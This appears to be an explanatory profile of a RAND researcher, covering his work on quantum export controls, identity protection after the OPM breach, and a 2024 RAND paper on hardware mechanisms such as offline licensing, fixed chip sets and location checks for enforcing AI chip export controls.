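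The team advised against export controls on quantum technology for now. In a passage quoted by Inside Quantum Technology, it argued that controls would slow the exchange of scientific ideas and could hurt small US start-ups, which might not find enough customers at home. The team wanted the government to keep funding a broad range of research and to protect important quantum firms from hackers. Edward Parker, the lead author, told Nextgov (*Quantum Tech Still Too Young to Warrant Export Controls, Defense Advisers Warn*, 2022) that general-purpose quantum computers were still many years away. He thought protecting communications before such machines arrived was more important than knowing which country was ahead.

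In the same year, Gonzales published arguments for sanctions on Huawei and against export controls on quantum technology. The two positions are compatible because the circumstances were different. Huawei was an established company that depended on foreign suppliers, so Washington knew whom it wanted to stop and had a way to do it. In quantum technology, nobody yet knew which approach would work, and a ban might have hurt the American firms trying to find out.

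In September 2024 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on some quantum computers and components. ITIF reported that month that large Chinese technology companies had recently left quantum research, and took this as a sign that the state was tightening its control of the field. Their departure makes private investment an even weaker measure of China's strength than it was in 2022. *An Assessment of U.S.-Allied Nations' Industrial Bases in Quantum Technology* (Parker, Silberglitt and colleagues, 2023) had already extended RAND's comparison to US allies. Gonzales is third of its nine authors.

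### What he argued alone

Gonzales made his clearest public argument under his own name after the theft of personnel records from the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency. The FBI had said the theft might affect up to 18 million people. In a July 2015 RAND commentary, *U.S. Needs a New Electronic Identity-Protection Strategy to Prevent 'Hybrid Warfare' Attacks*, he noted that none of the records had appeared for sale on criminal markets. Experts believed that Chinese intelligence was responsible and wanted the records for espionage.

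He thought the records could also be useful to an enemy in a conflict. He gave Estonia and Ukraine as early examples of "hybrid warfare", which combines cyberattacks with other means of pursuing military aims. In 2007 cyberattacks cut Estonians off from government websites and their bank accounts. An enemy that knew who served in the US government and military could break into their phones, follow their movements and listen to their private conversations. It could also blackmail them or disrupt their finances to distract them from their duties.

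He proposed a national strategy in which the government would issue each citizen an "identity key", a unique number or code, and find a way to protect it in online transactions. He thought the protection was probably the more important part. He suggested borrowing from Apple's and Google's mobile payment systems, or using encryption or single-use codes. A stolen single-use code would be of little use to a thief, unlike a Social Security number, which stays useful for years.

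This would help against fraud, including the false tax refund claims that Gonzales mentions. It would do much less about the espionage that worried him most. The stolen files showed who held security clearances and what jobs they did, and a foreign intelligence service would still have that information after people received new identity keys. The commentary also does not discuss the system's cost or the privacy risk of giving every citizen a government code for use online.

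Privacy does come up in his other solo work of this period, a chapter in a 2022 book on terrorism and transatlantic relations. *It's Getting Harder to Do* (Gonzales, 2022) examines how governments can counter jihadist and white supremacist terrorists who use the internet to recruit, train, plan attacks and spread their ideas. Governments have made detecting terrorists' communications a shared priority, but social media and messaging services keep multiplying, and a search for a few terrorists may expose many other people's messages. Strong encryption, one of the tools he had recommended in 2015 for protecting citizens' identities, also makes terrorists' messages harder to read.

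## What part did he play in RAND's work on controlling AI chips?

Gonzales is the second of seven authors of a 2024 RAND paper that examined two features that could limit what owners do with their AI chips. One slows a chip down unless its owner keeps renewing a license. The other stops small groups of chips from joining into the large clusters that train the most capable AI models. Later designers built on the paper, but two of his co-authors continued the work publicly, apparently without him.

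### The question from the Commerce Department

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips under a category called 3A090, and of computers containing them under 4A090. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces these controls, tightened them in October 2023. The categories depend on what a chip can do, so they apply to a buyer who needs a few chips as well as one building a huge cluster.

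In the same rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) asked the public for technical ways to keep controlled chips from working together in large numbers to train large "dual-use" AI models, meaning models with both civilian and military uses. The bureau could then exempt chips with such a safeguard from the two categories. It asked for proposals that would be hard to circumvent, and for comments on their cost, timing and likely demand.

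BIS also gave the example of a product with up to 256 AI accelerators (chips specialized for AI work) that exchange data freely among themselves. The product could transfer no more than 1 gigabyte per second (GB/s) in at least one direction, either into or out of the product.

The limit would slow the training of a large model across many products. Each chip calculates corrections to the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the chips then have to combine their corrections. For a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, one full set of corrections is 200 GB, which would take 200 seconds to leave the product at 1 GB/s. Standard training methods combine corrections at every step, so a cluster of many such products would spend most of its time waiting. A customer training a small model inside one product would not notice the limit.

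RAND published the 81-page working paper *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* on January 18, 2024. Its subtitle repeats BIS's question almost word for word. Gabriel Kulp is the lead author and Gonzales the second, followed by Everett Smith, Lennart Heim, Prateek Puri, Michael Vermeer and Zev Winkelman. Winkelman had worked with Gonzales on Cloud-Trust. According to the abstract reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, the team considered which export-control goals the mechanisms could support, who might attack them and how, and what protections could counter the attacks.

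The title and timing of the paper make it very likely that RAND wrote it for BIS to read. BIS originally set a deadline of December 18, 2023, but other organizations were still commenting a month later. CSET (2024), a research center at Georgetown University, dated its comment January 17, the day before RAND's paper came out. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, answered the same question and welcomed the search for technical solutions. It is not clear whether RAND filed its paper as a formal comment or who paid for it.

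### Licenses that run out

A hardware-enabled governance mechanism (HEM) is a security feature in an AI chip or related hardware that enforces or supports a rule on how the chip may be used. Under the HEM known as offline licensing, a chip does only as much work as a renewable digital license allows. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, credit the RAND paper with the three basic parts: a license, a meter and a way of throttling the chip. They work together as follows:

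1. A regulator or other license provider issues a license for a set amount of computing and signs it with a secret cryptographic key. The chip holds a matching public key, which lets it recognize a genuine signature but not produce one.
2. A meter in the chip counts the work done. The RAND team listed several things it could count, including running time, energy, arithmetic operations and data sent to memory.
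3. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops. In RAND's version it falls to 1% of its normal performance, according to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of 20 ways to monitor or control AI computing.
4. The owner applies for a new license, and the provider decides whether to grant it.

The main purpose of licensing is to make stolen or smuggled chips nearly worthless. At 1% of normal speed, 10,000 smuggled chips do the work of 100. Licensing would also give a government some control after a sale, which an ordinary export license does not. If a buyer passed its chips to someone under sanctions, the provider could refuse to renew the chips' license.

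CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, had proposed the same idea ten days earlier, calling for "operating licenses" that a manufacturer or regulator would renew periodically. The RAND team noted a precedent in the licenses Intel already sold to unlock extra functions on some of its processors. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, credits both teams with offline licensing but says that they gave a broad overview and left the technical details open. He set out to provide the simplest possible design, using firmware, the built-in software that runs a chip.

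His design also guards against some obvious ways to cheat. Each license names one chip, so an owner can't copy it to others. Each license also has a higher number than the previous license's, so the chip can reject one it has already used.

### Chips that work only in their own group

The RAND team called its other mechanism a fixed set. O'Gara and Kulp credit the team with introducing the concept, though BIS had outlined much the same idea in its question. The manufacturer groups chips into a pod and authorizes each chip to communicate quickly only with the others in it, leaving a slower connection to anything outside. Each chip proves its identity with a secret key held in a protected part of its hardware. The chips also check for unauthorized changes, such as altered firmware or an extra chip, and shut down if they find one.

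This serves a narrower purpose than licensing. The owner of a fixed set of chips can use it at full speed for as long as it lasts, without asking anyone's permission, but can't easily combine it with other sets to train a very large model. That matches what BIS had asked for. It would suit a customer whom Washington trusts with only limited computing power, and no foreign authority could switch the chips off.

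However, chips in large clusters fail fairly often, and they are hard to replace in a pod that accepts no new ones. O'Gara and colleagues describe a more flexible version in which a regulator could raise or lower the number of chips that may connect. This would make repairs easier, but an attacker could then target the channel used to change the limit.

New training methods that combine corrections only occasionally are a more serious threat to the fixed set. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, and that one project, INTELLECT-1, combined its results only once every 38 minutes. At two bytes per parameter, a model of that size has 20 GB of corrections, which could leave a BIS-style pod in 20 seconds at 1 GB/s, so that limit would hardly slow such a project. The most advanced models are far larger,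 and it is unclear whether these methods can work at that scale. But a regulator would need a limit that stops the largest training runs and still allows legitimate scientific computing, and nobody has worked out what that limit is.

### Protecting a chip from its owner

Many of the necessary parts already exist in Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip when the paper appeared, according to Ansari's summary of the RAND team's account. The H100 has counters that track arithmetic operations, memory use, power and traffic between chips. Nvidia also fuses secret keys into each chip at manufacture, and the chip checks that its firmware has a valid signature before it starts.

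But Nvidia designed these protections for cloud customers who share machines and want to keep their data private. Under export controls, the likely attacker is the chip's owner, who has physical access to it and can take as long as necessary. The RAND team wrote that the existing features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack" (a GPU is the type of chip used for most AI work). It called for more research on keeping HEMs secure when an adversary has the chip.

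An owner could tamper with the chip or its firmware, falsify the meter or steal the secret keys. A government might also plant a weakness during design or manufacture, which would affect every chip made afterwards. Defenses include several layers of protection, tamper-resistant casings, and chips that erase their keys or disable themselves when they detect an intrusion. O'Gara and colleagues add independent audits and mathematical checks of the most important software. They point out that AI chips run very hot, so a sealed casing would have to let the heat out.

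### Rohlf's objections and the replies

Chris Rohlf, a security specialist, recommended the RAND and CNAS papers in April 2024 but doubted that HEMs could withstand attacks by a government. A state can buy many chips to experiment on, look for flaws in the firmware, and try to steal the manufacturer's designs. If it finds a flaw, the manufacturer can't easily repair the chips the state already has. Rohlf concluded that a HEM must be nearly perfect to have lasting value.

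Much depends on whether an attacker has to defeat the chips one at a time. Rohlf himself noted that a flaw in shared firmware might unlock every chip at little extra cost, whereas extracting a different key from each one could be very expensive. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes a design meant to force attackers to work chip by chip. It scatters thousands of small security blocks across each chip, each of which checks for a valid license, and an attacker would have to defeat a great many of them on every chip. Ansari doubts that Petrie's allowance of about 40,000 transistors per block leaves enough room for protection against some well-known attacks. A design mistake could also affect all the blocks at once, though Petrie suggests adding blocks of different designs.

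Ansari also rejects the standard of near-perfection, arguing that a HEM only has to make cheating more expensive than complying for commercial firms and criminals. Against governments, it should leave evidence of tampering that inspectors can find later, much as nuclear inspectors look for signs of diversion. This is a good answer for a treaty whose members accept inspections, but it does less for export controls, the subject of BIS's question, because a smuggler's customer in China won't let an American inspector in. In that case only the cost of the attack matters, and Rohlf's objection still largely applies.

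Rohlf also objected that a HEM gives no protection unless every sufficiently powerful chip has it, because an adversary will use the chips that don't. This goes too far as a criticism of BIS's proposal, which would have exempted only chips with the safeguard and kept export controls on the rest. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* similarly sets tighter rules for less secure chips, and includes fixed sets and licensing among the possible safeguards. A buyer in China would still have to smuggle an unprotected chip or use a Chinese one.

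Both options are realistic, though. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) judged that smuggling had probably reached a scale that significantly undermined the controls. Unprotected chips also accumulate while engineers develop the protected ones. According to Ansari, CNAS's 2024 study estimated that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop a full system, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough. If the firms had begun the day RAND published, the system would be widespread enough between mid-2029 and early 2032. O'Gara and Kulp's paper therefore favors methods that also work on existing chips, even though those methods are likely to be less secure.

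### The work after 2024

RAND held a workshop with 13 experts in April 2024. Kulp, Siu and Heim published the results in June 2025, and Gonzales was not a co-author. The paper with O'Gara, which had Kulp as one of its three lead authors, came out of a separate workshop in August 2024 and does not list Gonzales either. His only known public part in RAND's research on HEMs is therefore one co-written paper.

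Other researchers have since proposed far more ambitious uses for offline licensing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents it as a "pause button" that governments or a treaty body could use to halt large-scale AI development. The technology would be much the same, but the purpose is nearly the opposite of BIS's, which was to let more chips be sold under safe conditions.

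In the most recent feasibility ratings, Ansari calls limits on communication between chips speculative if they have to work inside the chip itself. He places secure hardware licensing at the research and development stage and rates software-only location checks as achievable in the near term.

In the meantime, Washington has relied on legal conditions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) discusses a policy of selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China under license. It found the license terms hard to audit and enforce after export, the weakness that HEMs are meant to fix.

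### Finding the chips

RAND says Gonzales has also examined the supply chain for advanced microchips and ways of locating AI chips. His selected works include no report devoted to either subject, and the 2024 paper is the only one on AI chips. He may have done this work for government clients who have not made it public.

The leading method of locating a chip relies on the speed of light. A server in a known place sends the chip a request over the internet, and the chip signs its reply with a key that no other chip has. The server measures how long the reply takes. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometers away. Using several servers can narrow down the area. According to Ansari, the researchers Brass and Aarne estimated that such a system would need a few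 dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

A slow reply proves little, because internet traffic takes indirect routes and is often delayed. A regulator could presume a violation whenever it can't rule out a forbidden location, but it would then accuse some honest owners, especially those near a border. Some secure data centers also have no internet connection.

ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* urges Congress to pass the Chip Security Act and make location checks central to US controls. GeoComply sells location technology, so it stands to gain. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* warns that built-in enforcement could drive foreign buyers to chips from other countries.

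Location checks would not stop a Chinese company from renting chips that stay in an approved data center abroad. In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology described remote access as among the easiest ways for restricted buyers to get around the controls. Congress was then considering a bill to clarify that export controls cover some forms of foreign remote access to computers in the United States. Implementing the bill would require stricter checks on customers' identities.

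### His own views on AI

Gonzales has made no known public statement of his own on how dangerous AI is or how governments should control it. His staff page describes what he studies but gives no opinion on either question, and none of the selected works he wrote alone is about AI. The 2024 paper doesn't reveal his views either, because BIS had already chosen the goal and asked only for ways to reach it. An engineer could help with that without believing that large AI models are a grave threat, or even that the export controls are wise.

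Some of his co-authors have said much more. Kulp's paper with O'Gara discusses AI-assisted biological weapons and the possible loss of human control over AI. In work that Ansari cites, Heim has warned that intrusive controls on computing could infringe civil liberties. Gonzales did not co-write those papers, though he may agree with either Kulp or Heim.
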